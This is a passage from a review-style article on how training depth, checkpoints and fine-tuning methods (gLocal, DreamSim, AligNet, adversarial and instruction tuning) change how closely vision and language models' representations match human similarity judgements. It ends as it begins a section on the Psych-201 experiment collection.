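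Varying the depth of the network gave the same inverted U. ResNets with fewer than six layers were worse at both classifying images and matching human judgements. Beyond six layers, accuracy increased but perceptual agreement fell. As a result, a 3-layer and a 200-layer ResNet had similar perceptual scores, although their accuracies differed by 45 percentage points. Varying width or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) generally produced the same trade-off. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, instead reduced both accuracy and perceptual agreement.

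Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline, but none accounted for it. Overfitting is unlikely, because accuracy on new photographs did not fall during these runs. For patches on which people agreed unanimously, the gap between the distances to the nearer and the farther patch stayed roughly constant as training continued, so the networks had not simply become less sensitive to distortions. Choosing the best single layer did not remove the decline in ResNet-200, since that layer still scored lower than the same layer at the early checkpoint.

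The number of classes explained only part of the difference between networks. When the team trained ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 on random subsets of 50 to 900 ImageNet classes, the gap between them shrank with fewer classes but did not close. Mehta and Bonner instead merged narrow classes into broad ones. A random 50 of the 1,000 classes are still narrow, so the result is weak evidence of how broad labels would affect perceptual agreement.

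Fitting a linear layer to the human choices reduced the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 from 1.5 points to 0.8. About half of that gap therefore seems to come from how the networks weight their features.

Given these results, accuracy is a poor substitute for a perceptual test when a damaged network is being retrained. A partly retrained network could match human judgements better than the fully trained original, and the match could then worsen as further retraining restored its accuracy.

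### Conceptual structure during training

Conceptual agreement may not decline as perceptual agreement does. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) tracks something closer to conceptual similarity, but it measures agreement with the similarity in meaning between classes, which is at best a proxy for people's judgements. In both convolutional networks and vision transformers, this agreement rose quickly, dipped slightly and then levelled off. Most of the gain came in roughly the first 25 epochs, while accuracy continued to improve substantially for the first 50 to 100.

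If human judgements follow a similar pattern, a network acquires most of its broad conceptual structure well before it finishes learning to classify, and then keeps most of it. The study also found that networks with similar accuracy could differ in their level of agreement, as Muttenthaler and colleagues had found for human odd-one-out choices.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied how well language models predict human reading behaviour at different stages of pretraining. The fit improves up to a tipping point and then stalls or gets worse. They traced this change to a short period in which specialised attention heads emerge. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on. Their experiments suggest that the transition changes how the model learns afterwards, so that further training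 keeps reducing the fit, and that the attention patterns themselves do not cause the decline. Reading behaviour is not a similarity judgement, but the result shows that the cause of a decline may lie earlier in training than the decline itself.

### A withdrawn result from a checkpoint study

Checkpoint studies are vulnerable to errors that change between measurements. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared four learning rules by measuring small networks at eight points over 40 epochs. It reported in May that one epoch of backpropagation removed 90 per cent of the match with V1, while two rules that rely on local signals removed 25 and 31 per cent. In August, Leutenegger withdrew the claim that the local rules preserve the match better.

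The error was in batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using the mean and spread of its activations. During training, these are calculated from the current batch of images, but during testing the network should use stored averages. The networks trained with the two local rules had stayed in training mode during the measurements, which repeatedly removed the drift in activations that the study was meant to detect. With the error fixed, predictive coding, one of the local rules, lowered the match with V1 by 0.040, compared with 0.031 for backpropagation. But the first-layer weights under predictive coding had moved by only about 2 per cent of their initial size, so the stored averages may have caused most of the apparent change, though Leutenegger did not test this directly.

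According to the August correction, training reduces the match with V1 under every rule. According to a later note, this conclusion also depends on the analysis, because after the units in the follow-up described earlier were rescaled, the trained network matched V1 slightly better than the untrained one. That reanalysis covers only the end of training, so how the match changes during training remains uncertain.

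Fine-tuning and damage can also shift the activations that batch normalisation relies on, so the same mistake could easily look like a loss or recovery of alignment with human judgements. One simple check is to process the same photograph in two different batches. In testing mode, its representation should be the same both times, apart from rounding. The stored averages may also no longer suit an altered network or a new set of photographs. Mehta and Bonner recalculated them before measuring their networks, using no photographs from the final test, and did the same for the untrained controls.

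## Fine-tuning on human judgements

In the experiments so far, any match with human judgements was a by-product of training on something else. Researchers can also train networks on the judgements directly. Networks trained this way should score better on the kind of judgement used for training, so it is more informative to test whether the improvement extends to other judgements and whether the network can still do ordinary tasks. The main methods differ in how much of the network they change. The gLocal method applies a linear transform to the output of a frozen network, DreamSim trains small corrections to the existing weights, and AligNet updates every weight. Human judgements can also guide pruning, which removes parts of the network.

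### A linear transform that preserves local structure

Once categories form well-separated clusters, ordinary classification and contrastive training do little to constrain where those clusters lie relative to one another. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) used the THINGS odd-one-out choices to guide this arrangement. They left the network's weights unchanged and replaced each representation *x* with *Wx* + *b*, fitting the matrix *W* and the vector *b* to the human choices.

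Their simplest version, the naive transform, is almost the same as the linear probe described earlier. It minimises

L_global + λ‖W‖²

where L_global is the average negative log-probability of the pairs that people kept together. For one version of CLIP, this raised THINGS accuracy from 46.71 to 60.13 per cent. But it also lowered average accuracy on few-shot tasks, in which a simple classifier learns from five examples of each category, from 67.71 to 47.62 per cent.

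The penalty term is the likely cause. Human choices on random triplets rarely depend on differences within a category. Suppose that one unit separates animals from tools, another separates huskies from malamutes, and *W* multiplies them by w₁ and w₂. A large w₁ helps to predict the human choices, but those choices contain almost no information about w₂. Since the penalty is w₁² + w₂², it is lowest when w₂ is zero, which erases the difference between the breeds. In a large CLIP network, only 12.2 per cent of ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbour after the naive transform.

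A better penalty discourages departures from the original geometry. The global transform uses λ‖W − mI‖², where *I* is the identity matrix and *m* is the average of the diagonal entries of *W*. This penalty is zero when every unit is multiplied by the same amount. In the example it becomes (w₁ − w₂)²/2, which is smallest when w₂ equals w₁, so the breeds remain separated. With this penalty, 73.7 per cent of photographs kept their nearest neighbour.

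The gLocal transform adds a further term, calculated on ImageNet photographs. For each photograph *i*, a softmax turns its similarities to all the others into probabilities, pᵢⱼ before the transform and qᵢⱼ after it. A temperature setting controls how strongly these probabilities concentrate on the nearest neighbours. With *n* photographs, the local loss is

L_local = −(1/(n² − n)) Σ pᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ

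which is lowest when the transform leaves the probabilities unchanged. The full objective is

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − mI‖²

where α sets the balance between matching people and preserving neighbours. The share of preserved neighbours rose only slightly, to 76.3 per cent, so the new penalty had already done most of the work.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the transforms on held-out THINGS objects and on three other sets of judgements. Marcie King's team and Radoslaw Cichy's team each collected one of these sets in 2019 by having people arrange photographs on a screen. The third was Peterson and colleagues' ratings. The table gives the results for the same version of CLIP. Results for THINGS and the ordinary tasks are percentages, and the other rows are Spearman correlations. Anomaly detection means spotting images that don't belong to a given class.

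| Test | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS triplets | 46.71 | 60.13 | 60.05 |
| King arrangements | 0.355 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
| Cichy arrangements | 0.363 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Peterson ratings | 0.260 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Few-shot learning | 67.71 | 47.62 | 69.91 |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

Preserving the neighbours therefore barely reduced alignment. The two goals conflict little because they mostly concern different parts of the representation. After the gLocal transform, the ten largest principal components resembled those of the naive version, while the remaining 758 stayed closer to the original.

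Performance on ordinary tasks improved most where broad categories mattered. One few-shot test, Entity-13, has 13 broad classes and uses different subclasses for training and testing, so a classifier might learn "animal" from some species and be tested on others. Accuracy on it rose from 65.34 to 71.94 per cent. On the narrow classes of CIFAR-100 and on a set of textures, two other versions of CLIP lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points. Networks trained only on ImageNet labels improved on the broad-class tests but hardly at all elsewhere. The researchers suspect that these networks don't capture the concepts people use to organise objects, so a linear transform can't bring those concepts out.

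Fitting the transform to choices that deliberately contradicted the human ones either left the representation unchanged or made it much worse for ordinary tasks. This is good evidence that the gains depended on the content of the judgements and not merely on extra fitting.

### Low-rank fine-tuning on image triplets

DreamSim, which Stephanie Fu, Netanel Tamir and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the network itself through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps the original weight matrices frozen and adds a learned correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A matrix connecting 768 units to 768 others has 589,824 entries, while the two thin matrices for a rank-16 correction have 2 × 768 × 16 = 24,576 in total, about 4 per cent as many.

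Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, tested how this method affects performance on ordinary tasks. They trained on NIGHTS, a dataset in which each item consists of a synthetic reference image and two variations. Six to ten people judged each item, and all of them picked the same variation as more similar to the reference. The variations show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, colour, shape or the number of objects. NIGHTS therefore covers a level of similarity between that of the distorted patches of Zhang and colleagues and that of the unrelated objects of THINGS.

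If d₁ is the distance from the reference to the variation that people chose and d₂ is the distance to the other one, the loss is

max(0, 0.05 − (d₂ − d₁))

where each distance is one minus the cosine similarity. For distances of 0.28 and 0.30 the loss is 0.03, even though the network already agrees with people. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the item stops affecting the weights.

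The researchers tuned five networks and a combination of three of them. Tuning helped most where the task relied directly on distances between images. One such task was estimating the number of objects in a picture from the object counts of the pictures with the nearest representations. Tuning reduced the error in 35 of 36 comparisons. On simple computer-generated scenes, CLIP's average error fell from 1.09 objects to 0.81. Tuning also improved every network at matching customers' photographs of clothes to a shop's photographs of the same items. CLIP's first match was correct 4.59 per cent of the time before tuning and 8.62 per cent afterwards, and the combined network improved from 13.54 to 23.39 per cent.

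Performance on ordinary classification mostly got worse after fine-tuning. The next table shows the change for each of seven sets of natural images, averaged over the six models and measured with a linear classifier trained on each representation.

| Data set | Average change (points) | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | −4.2 | 6 of 6 |
| Pets | −3.7 | 6 of 6 |
| DTD (textures) | −3.2 | 6 of 6 |
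| CIFAR-100 (objects) | −2.8 | 6 of 6 |
| Flowers102 | −2.7 | 6 of 6 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | −0.4 | 4 of 6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | +3.8 | 1 of 6 |

Sundaram and colleagues suggest that tuning on NIGHTS harms fine distinctions because pictures from different categories, such as two breeds of cat, can look much alike. The loss, unlike gLocal's, also has no term for preserving the original neighbours. Results on medical and satellite images were mixed, and most changes were small.

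On the same computer-generated scenes, the nearest-neighbour error in counting fell after tuning in all six models, but a classifier trained to name the exact number did worse in five of them. The researchers attribute this to the scoring, which gives a classifier no credit for being off by only one. Another possibility is that tuning made number more prominent in the distances between representations without making more information about it available to a classifier. This would be the same distinction as the one between zero-shot and probe scores. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

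The kind of judgement also mattered. The team repeated the tuning with triplets from three other sources, using 13,900 from each to match the size of the NIGHTS training set. THINGS triplets made counting and clothes matching worse, while distorted patches and triplets built from ImageNet categories made little difference. THINGS judgements had improved few-shot learning in the gLocal study, so the harm here is probably due to both the choice of tasks and the lack of a safeguard for local structure. Even with NIGHTS, clothes matching declined after about 1,000 training steps, although it stayed above its original level.

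### Distillation from a human-aligned teacher

THINGS has millions of judgements but only one photograph for each of its 1,854 objects, so a large network can easily overfit. In a 2025 *Nature* paper on abstraction levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues avoid this problem by training one network to imitate human judgements and then using it to label new triplets for other networks to learn from. They call the resulting data set AligNet.

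The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained to match images with captions. The researchers fitted VICE to the human choices to estimate how likely people were to make each choice in a triplet. They then fitted a linear transform, with the same penalty as the global transform, to make the teacher's probabilities match these estimates. For the knife, the table and the candelabra, fitting to a single recorded choice would push the teacher towards one answer, but the estimated probabilities preserve people's disagreement. The transform raised the teacher's THINGS accuracy from 44.24 to 61.70 per cent.

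Next, they passed 1.28 million ImageNet photographs through the transformed teacher and grouped them by *k*-means clustering, which assigns each photograph to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its photographs, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The clusters roughly correspond to broad categories, although the clustering uses no labels. Each new triplet contains two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The main experiments used ten million of these triplets.

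A student network then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For each triplet, a softmax converts the three pairwise similarities into probabilities *p* for the teacher and *q* for the student. With *B* triplets in a batch, the student minimises

(1/B) Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where the sum covers all three pairs in every triplet. The first part, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second part pulls the student's weights θ towards their pretrained values θ₀, so that fine-tuning doesn't discard more of the old representation than it has to.

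To test alignment at several levels of detail, the team collected a new set of odd-one-out choices, called Levels, from 473 people. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from the same category, and boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. The table gives scores before and after fine-tuning for four students of the same size. The THINGS and Levels rows are percentages, and the others are Spearman correlations.

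| Test | ViT-B (labels) | DINOv2 (no labels) | CapPa (captions) | SigLIP (captions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 34.9 → 60.5 | 51.2 → 62.1 | 40.6 → 62.1 | 43.2 → 62.5 |
| Cichy arrangements | 0.06 → 0.75 | 0.49 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.74 | 0.28 → 0.75 |
| King arrangements | 0.05 → 0.66 | 0.46 → 0.66 | 0.30 → 0.66 | 0.33 → 0.66 |
| Peterson, mixed set | 0.09 → 0.70 | 0.48 → 0.70 | 0.35 → 0.70 | 0.39 → 0.71 |
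| Peterson, single categories | 0.23 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.33 → 0.48 |
| Levels, coarse | 36.1 → 67.7 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 43.0 → 66.1 | 46.9 → 68.5 |
| Levels, fine | 46.0 → 60.0 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 53.4 → 60.9 |
| Levels, boundary | 88.7 → 94.0 | 89.7 → 93.5 | 70.4 → 93.1 | 82.0 → 93.8 |

The student networks differed widely before fine-tuning but were similar afterwards, much as the fitted networks were in the simulations. Most of the improvement was in coarse judgements, as one would expect from the THINGS data. Within single categories, fine-tuning improved the match to human ratings of animals and automobiles but had no clear benefit for fruits, furniture or vegetables. An older network, DINOv1, scored 62.92 per cent on the fine triplets both before and after fine-tuning. Scores on Zhang and colleagues' distorted patches rose or fell by less than two points.

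The largest gains are partly due to a low starting score. This ViT-B started barely above chance on THINGS, whereas another label-trained ViT-B scored 50.6 per cent in Colin and colleagues' comparison. Using dot products instead of cosine similarity may have lowered the starting score, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the network's correlations with the arrangements were also close to zero, and those use normalised similarities.

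On coarse triplets, every student scored above the human reliability score of 61.92 per cent, which is how often one participant agreed with the majority of the other four. Exceeding this score doesn't mean a network is more human-like than people, because the score, like the human score for distorted patches, isn't a ceiling.

Mahner and colleagues later examined nine networks fine-tuned on human judgements. After fine-tuning, the networks' dimensions were more widely shared with other networks in eight of the nine cases, and the networks better predicted both human odd-one-out choices and recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex. Training on judgements can therefore also improve brain alignment, which is a separate target.

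### What the human judgements contribute

A student might improve simply because it learns from a stronger network. To check this, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with the original teacher, which had not been transformed towards human judgements. They also applied the linear transform to each student's own representation, without distillation. The table compares the THINGS accuracies in per cent.

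| Student | Original | Unaligned teacher | Linear transform only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 34.92 | 47.47 | 45.47 | 60.45 |
| ViT-L | 34.84 | 49.30 | 44.40 | 60.75 |
| DINOv2 | 51.24 | 49.49 | 60.51 | 62.13 |
| CapPa | 40.58 | 46.97 | 61.04 | 62.11 |
| SigLIP | 43.20 | 46.44 | 61.53 | 62.54 |

The unaligned teacher accounts for about half of the gain for ViT-B but none for DINOv2, whose accuracy fell slightly without the human data.

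With the linear transform, the last three networks came within two points of AligNet, so nearly all the information needed to predict these choices was already present and only had to be reweighted. The two label-trained networks remained about 15 points behind, which suggests that they needed changes in earlier layers. This fits the gLocal team's suspicion about networks trained only on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning had a clearer advantage on the fine triplets of Levels, where CapPa reached 60.2 per cent, compared with 53.1 per cent with the linear transform.

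Fine-tuning on AligNet also improved performance on many ordinary tasks. When a classifier saw one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and data set. It also rose for every network on tests with unfamiliar subclasses, and by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. But SigLIP got slightly worse on corrupted images and on drawings and other artistic versions of objects.

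Human judgements contributed less to these gains than the before-and-after scores suggest. In one-example classification, students of an unaligned teacher gained nearly as much as students of the aligned teacher, whose advantage was small but statistically significant. The choice of triplets mattered more, as randomly sampled triplets gave consistently and substantially worse results than those based on clusters. Clusters worked as well as ImageNet's category labels, so the benefit seems to come from pairing similar images with a dissimilar one, whether clusters or labels identify them.

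The team also fine-tuned two student models directly on the THINGS choices, trying many settings. In nearly every case, this lowered one-example accuracy on ImageNet below that of the original network. It also gave lower accuracy on THINGS than AligNet did, which suggests overfitting to the small set of photographs. The researchers note that the two approaches also differ in how they sample triplets and whether they use probabilities or single choices.

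A ViT-B trained on AligNet from random weights came close to the pretrained students on THINGS and on some of the tests with unfamiliar subclasses. Yet its one-example accuracy on ImageNet was only about 27 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for SigLIP. A network can thus acquire much of the human-like geometry without the general ability that usually accompanies it.

### Judgements of social videos

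The same approach also works for stimuli other than photographs of objects. In *Aligning Video Models with Human Social Judgments via Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Garcia and Isik (2025) collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgements from 245 people, using 250 three-second clips of everyday activities and social situations. They asked participants to focus on what the people in the clips were doing, whereas the THINGS instructions did not specify which aspect of the items to compare.

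Before any fine-tuning, the best video network, TimeSformer, matched 63.59 per cent of the participants' choices on held-out clips. A language model given only a one-sentence caption of each clip matched 70.38 per cent, though the participants had never seen the captions. The test set contained 368 triplets, so each percentage has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. The language model probably did better because a short caption describes what people are doing and leaves out most of the visual detail, whereas TimeSformer had learned to name actions.

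Garcia and Isik fine-tuned TimeSformer with low-rank corrections that made up less than 2 per cent of its parameters. Their objective combines two losses:

α L_triplet + β L_RSA

The triplet loss has the same form as DreamSim's, with a margin of 0.2. The RSA loss is the negative correlation between the network's distances and the human dissimilarities. It needs many pairs at once, so the researchers applied it only six times per pass through the data, each time to a sample of 24 clips. They kept α at 0.7 and gradually raised β from 0.3 to 0.7, so the broad arrangement of the clips had more influence later in training.

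Alignment, measured as the squared rank correlation between network and human similarities, rose by 58 per cent, from 0.102 to about 0.16, exceeding the language model's 0.134. The combined loss did better than either part alone. Replacing the RSA steps with extra triplet training also improved alignment, but by less, so the RSA loss contributed something beyond additional training.

The fine-tuned network also represented several social attributes more clearly. A linear probe predicted people's ratings of intimacy, emotional tone, dominance and communication better than before, although the fine-tuning did not use these ratings. The probes used the same 250 clips and the same split, so they test new attributes only on familiar kinds of scene.

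### Predicting how people learn

A network that represents objects more as people do might also predict how people learn about them. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, using two tasks based on THINGS photographs. In one, 91 people learned by trial and error which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each object as a gift. In the other, 82 people repeatedly chose between two objects to earn points. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related the objects were. No participant saw the same photograph twice, so they had to generalise from the start.

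For each of 86 networks, the team trained a simple linear learner on the network's representations of the photographs a participant had already seen. The learner then made a prediction for the next trial, and the team used these predictions to model the participant's choices. They scored each network by

R² = 1 − L_model / L_random

where L is the negative log-likelihood of the choices. Random guessing between two options gives an average L of 0.69 per choice, so a model with an average of 0.52 would score 0.25.

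The comparison covered three kinds of human-aligned networks, gLocal, DreamSim and Harmonization, each with an otherwise similar baseline. Harmonization, a 2022 method by Thomas Fel and colleagues, trains a classifier on the usual labels and also rewards it for relying on the parts of an image that people find important, as recorded in human attention maps. Some gLocal and Harmonization networks predicted people's choices better than their baselines, but others did not, and DreamSim predicted them worse than its baseline.

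The result is particularly informative for gLocal, which had an advantage because it was trained on the THINGS judgements, and the hidden rules came from dimensions that Hebart and colleagues had derived from judgements of the same kind. On average, gLocal and Harmonization made the linear learner more accurate on the tasks, but a more accurate learner does not necessarily make the same choices as people, including their mistakes. The original representations may already have separated metal, food and animals well enough for a linear learner, which would leave little for the transform to add.

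DreamSim's failure is easier to explain, because it learns from NIGHTS, and accuracy on NIGHTS was unrelated to how well the networks predicted human learning. Success at predicting human learning correlated at 0.54 with zero-shot accuracy on THINGS and at −0.48 with agreement with human attention maps. Relying on the same parts of an image as people do therefore seems different from grouping objects as they do, and a method that targets one may not help with the other.

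The study did not include AligNet. It also used only two tasks, both with simple rules, so a method could still help predict other kinds of learning.

### New items, tasks and people

Gains on new items are well established for objects. The gLocal transform improved accuracy on THINGS objects left out of the fitting, and both gLocal and AligNet improved the match with arrangements and ratings from other laboratories. The data from other laboratories are a strong test because they came from different photographs, different participants and different ways of asking for judgements. Levels is a slightly easier test of AligNet because both its images and those used for fine-tuning come from ImageNet.

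For new kinds of judgement, training on THINGS improves alignment much more on broad categories than on differences within a category, and it barely changes alignment on distorted patches. The methods also give each pair of images a fixed similarity, regardless of the third image in a triplet. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* addresses it.

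Performance on ordinary tasks depends largely on what the fine-tuning objective preserves. The naive transform and direct training on THINGS both improved or aimed to improve alignment, but lost distinctions that THINGS rarely tests. Preserving neighbours, or staying close to the original weights while learning from far more images, avoided most of that damage. Someone repairing a network could use the same safeguards, but would have to choose carefully which version to stay close to, because a penalty that preserves the neighbours in a damaged network could also preserve the damage.

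The improvements extend beyond the people who supplied the training choices, since every data set had its own participants, but it is harder to say how widely they apply. The methods fit responses pooled over many people, and most of the tests score agreement with an average or a majority. The participants in Levels were also all recruited online, aged between 18 and 50, and fluent in English. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that representations may vary systematically between individuals and cultures, so a network could move closer to the average while moving away from some people. To test for this, researchers would need to score the network before and after fine-tuning against each person's own repeated judgements, preferably including people from groups that did not contribute to the training data.

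## Fine-tuning on other tasks

Most fine-tuning uses no human similarity judgements. Developers may train a network to recognise drawings, resist tampering or follow instructions, using an objective that rewards only success at that task. Alignment can rise or fall as a side effect, because task training leaves much of the representational geometry free to change. Whether it rises or falls depends on the task, the test items, and whether researchers compare human judgements with the network's representations or with its answers.

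### From photographs to drawings

People recognise a line drawing of an object about as well as a photograph, but networks trained on photographs usually do not. In *From photos to sketches*, Johannes Singer, Katja Seeliger and colleagues tested VGG-16 on a photograph, a line drawing and a rougher sketch of each of 42 objects. They also collected odd-one-out choices from 742 people, each of whom saw only one type of picture, and used RSA to compare these choices with the network's layers.

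The network's middle layers arranged the drawings much as they arranged the photographs. In the later layers the two arrangements diverged, and the drawings and sketches formed a cluster apart from the photographs. An untrained VGG-16 showed no such divergence, so training on photographs probably caused it. A simple classifier could still separate drawings of natural and man-made objects using the late activations, but a classifier trained on the photographs' activations failed on the drawings.

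The team froze the earlier layers, because they already seemed general enough, and fine-tuned only the later ones. The training set, ImageNet-Sketch, has about 51,000 drawings covering the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives the change in the network's correlation with human similarity judgements.

| Pictures | People | Network before | Network after | Match with human similarity |
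|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97 | 79 | 86 | Fell |
| Drawings | 96 | 14 | 79 | Rose |
| Sketches | 90 | 2 | 21 | Rose |

The changes in the last column were significant in every fine-tuned layer, whereas the change in accuracy was significant only for drawings. Accuracy was therefore not a reliable guide to alignment. After fine-tuning, the network was no worse at naming photographs, but the distances between its representations of them matched people's judgements less well. The match improved for sketches, although the network still misnamed most of them.

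ImageNet-Sketch contains no photographs, so nothing in the training objective preserved the network's earlier arrangement of photographs. That may explain the fall, but RSA cannot show whether the late layers lost information or only weighted it differently. The study also had no control network given the same amount of further training on photographs, and it tested one architecture on a small set of objects.

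The improvement for drawings may mostly reflect broad categories. *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks* (2024) compared five networks with human judgements of line drawings. For sketches of recognisable objects, category information dominated the judgements, and the networks' features added little. The match with human judgements could therefore improve even when a network misnamed a sketch, if the wrong name belonged to the right broad category.

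### Resisting invisible changes to images

A different kind of fine-tuning improves agreement on perceptual judgements. Networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network fail. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, fine-tuned CLIP and DINO on ImageNet photographs to resist such alterations. Their main method, FARE, minimises

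max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

where φ₀(x) is the original network's representation of photograph *x*, and φ(x + δ) is the fine-tuned network's representation of the same photograph after an alteration δ. The maximum is over all alterations that change no pixel value by more than 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For each photograph, the procedure searches for the alteration that moves the representation furthest from the original, then adjusts the weights to bring it back. It uses no labels and no human judgements.

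The table gives zero-shot agreement with people, in per cent, on the NIGHTS triplets and on the distorted patches of Zhang and colleagues.

| Network | NIGHTS | Distorted patches |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1 → 91.1 | 69.1 → 74.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7 → 87.2 | 65.6 → 73.2 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2 → 90.9 | 71.5 → 74.4 |

The fine-tuning also made the smaller CLIP more robust to attack, as intended. An attack on the reference images reduced the original model's accuracy on NIGHTS from 85.1 per cent to zero, but the fine-tuned version still scored 71.8 per cent.

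This is good evidence of cause and effect because the method has a built-in control. The fine-tuned network starts as a copy of the original, so without the alterations the loss would be zero from the start and the weights would not change. More exposure to ImageNet therefore cannot explain the gains. They likely arise because people do not see the alterations, so a network that learns to ignore them has to rely more on features that people can see.

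Croce and colleagues also tried TeCoA, which trains CLIP to classify the altered photographs correctly. It raised the larger CLIP's scores to 89.1 and 74.0 per cent. Kumar and colleagues had found that perceptual agreement declines late in ordinary classification training, so the alterations seem to matter more than whether the training objective uses labels. Neither test measures whether this fine-tuning also makes the model arrange broad categories, such as animals, tools and vehicles, more as people do.

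### Instruction tuning and concept structure

A base language model is trained only to predict the next word in large collections of text. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of requests and good responses. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 models whose weights are free to download, some with instruction tuning and some without. They asked each model about 35,000 triplets drawn from 128 THINGS concepts. For example, they asked whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car.

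From each model's answers, the team fitted a map that places the concepts in 30 dimensions. They rotated, shifted and scaled this map to fit a map derived from human choices as closely as possible, and scored the model by

R² = 1 − (remaining squared error) / (squared variation in the human map)

Instruction-tuned models scored higher on average, by about five times the standard error of the difference (*t* = 5.11). Instruction tuning was still the strongest predictor of the score in a regression that controlled for model size, the amount of training data and other properties. It also predicted a better match on a separate set of 213 emotion words.

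Comparing released models gives weak evidence about what fine-tuning does. If developers tuned only their better base models, the tuned models would score higher even if tuning had no effect. A regression can adjust for recorded differences between models, but developers often disclose little about their training data. Studdiford and colleagues therefore describe their evidence as correlational.

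Measuring one model before and after tuning removes most of these differences, because both versions share their pretraining. For four models, the team could test saved versions from successive stages of tuning. Supervised tuning trains a model to imitate sample responses. Preference tuning trains it to favour the better of two responses. The final stage rewards answers that a program can check.

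| Model | Base | Supervised tuning | Preference tuning | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |

All four models finished above their base scores, and scores rose in nine of the eleven stages. But Llama's score fell during supervised tuning, and in the final stage OLMo 7B lost about two thirds of its earlier gain. With so few models, the evidence for the effect of any particular stage is weak.

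The measure also has a problem, because the maps come from answers rather than activations. A base model has not been trained to answer questions. If its representations were perfectly human-like but it picked one of the two options at random on 40 per cent of the questions, its answers would agree with its representations only 80 per cent of the time, and the fitted map would be blurred. Instruction tuning could sharpen that map just by making the model answer the question.

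### Word triplets and activations

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing activations directly. It used 2,539 word triplets, and for each one at least 17 people had said which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. A model's choice was the word whose representation had the higher cosine similarity to that of the third word, and its score was the share of triplets on which it agreed with the majority of people. For "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", but every base model chose "rat".

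The study covers 14 models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The table shows each family's range of scores in per cent, using the best layer of each version.

| Family | Models | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron | 1 | 59 | 78 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 66–67 | 78–80 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 77 | 79–82 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 78–81 | 80–82 |
| OpenELM | 4 | 77–82 | 77–81 |

The Minitron and Qwen models gained 11 to 19 points, while the other nine gained one point on average. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a change of one point may be noise. Instruction tuning therefore made a large difference only to models that started with low scores. The others already scored close to the average person, who agreed with the majority 82 per cent of the time, although a model could in principle score higher.

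These pairs are much better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, but they do not isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The differences within a pair reflect everything the company did to the base model, and no control model received the same amount of further training on ordinary text. The team also did not fit a probe, so it is unclear whether the base Qwen models lacked information about word meanings or whether that information was present but had little effect on the distances between their representations.

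Linhardt and colleagues also presented the triplets to the instruction-tuned models as questions. The smallest Qwen scored 80 per cent based on its activations but only 44 per cent based on its answers, which is worse than guessing. The smallest Llama scored 80 and 48 per cent respectively. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the two scores were within about a percentage point of each other. A small model's answers are thus a poor guide to its representations. This makes it hard to interpret the scores of the smaller models in Studdiford and colleagues' comparison, some of which had only about 100 million parameters.

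### Agreement with human choices

Tuning seems to have the opposite effect on how well language models predict people's responses in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people decide whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words. The team scored each model by the average negative log-probability it gave to people's responses, so lower scores mean better predictions.

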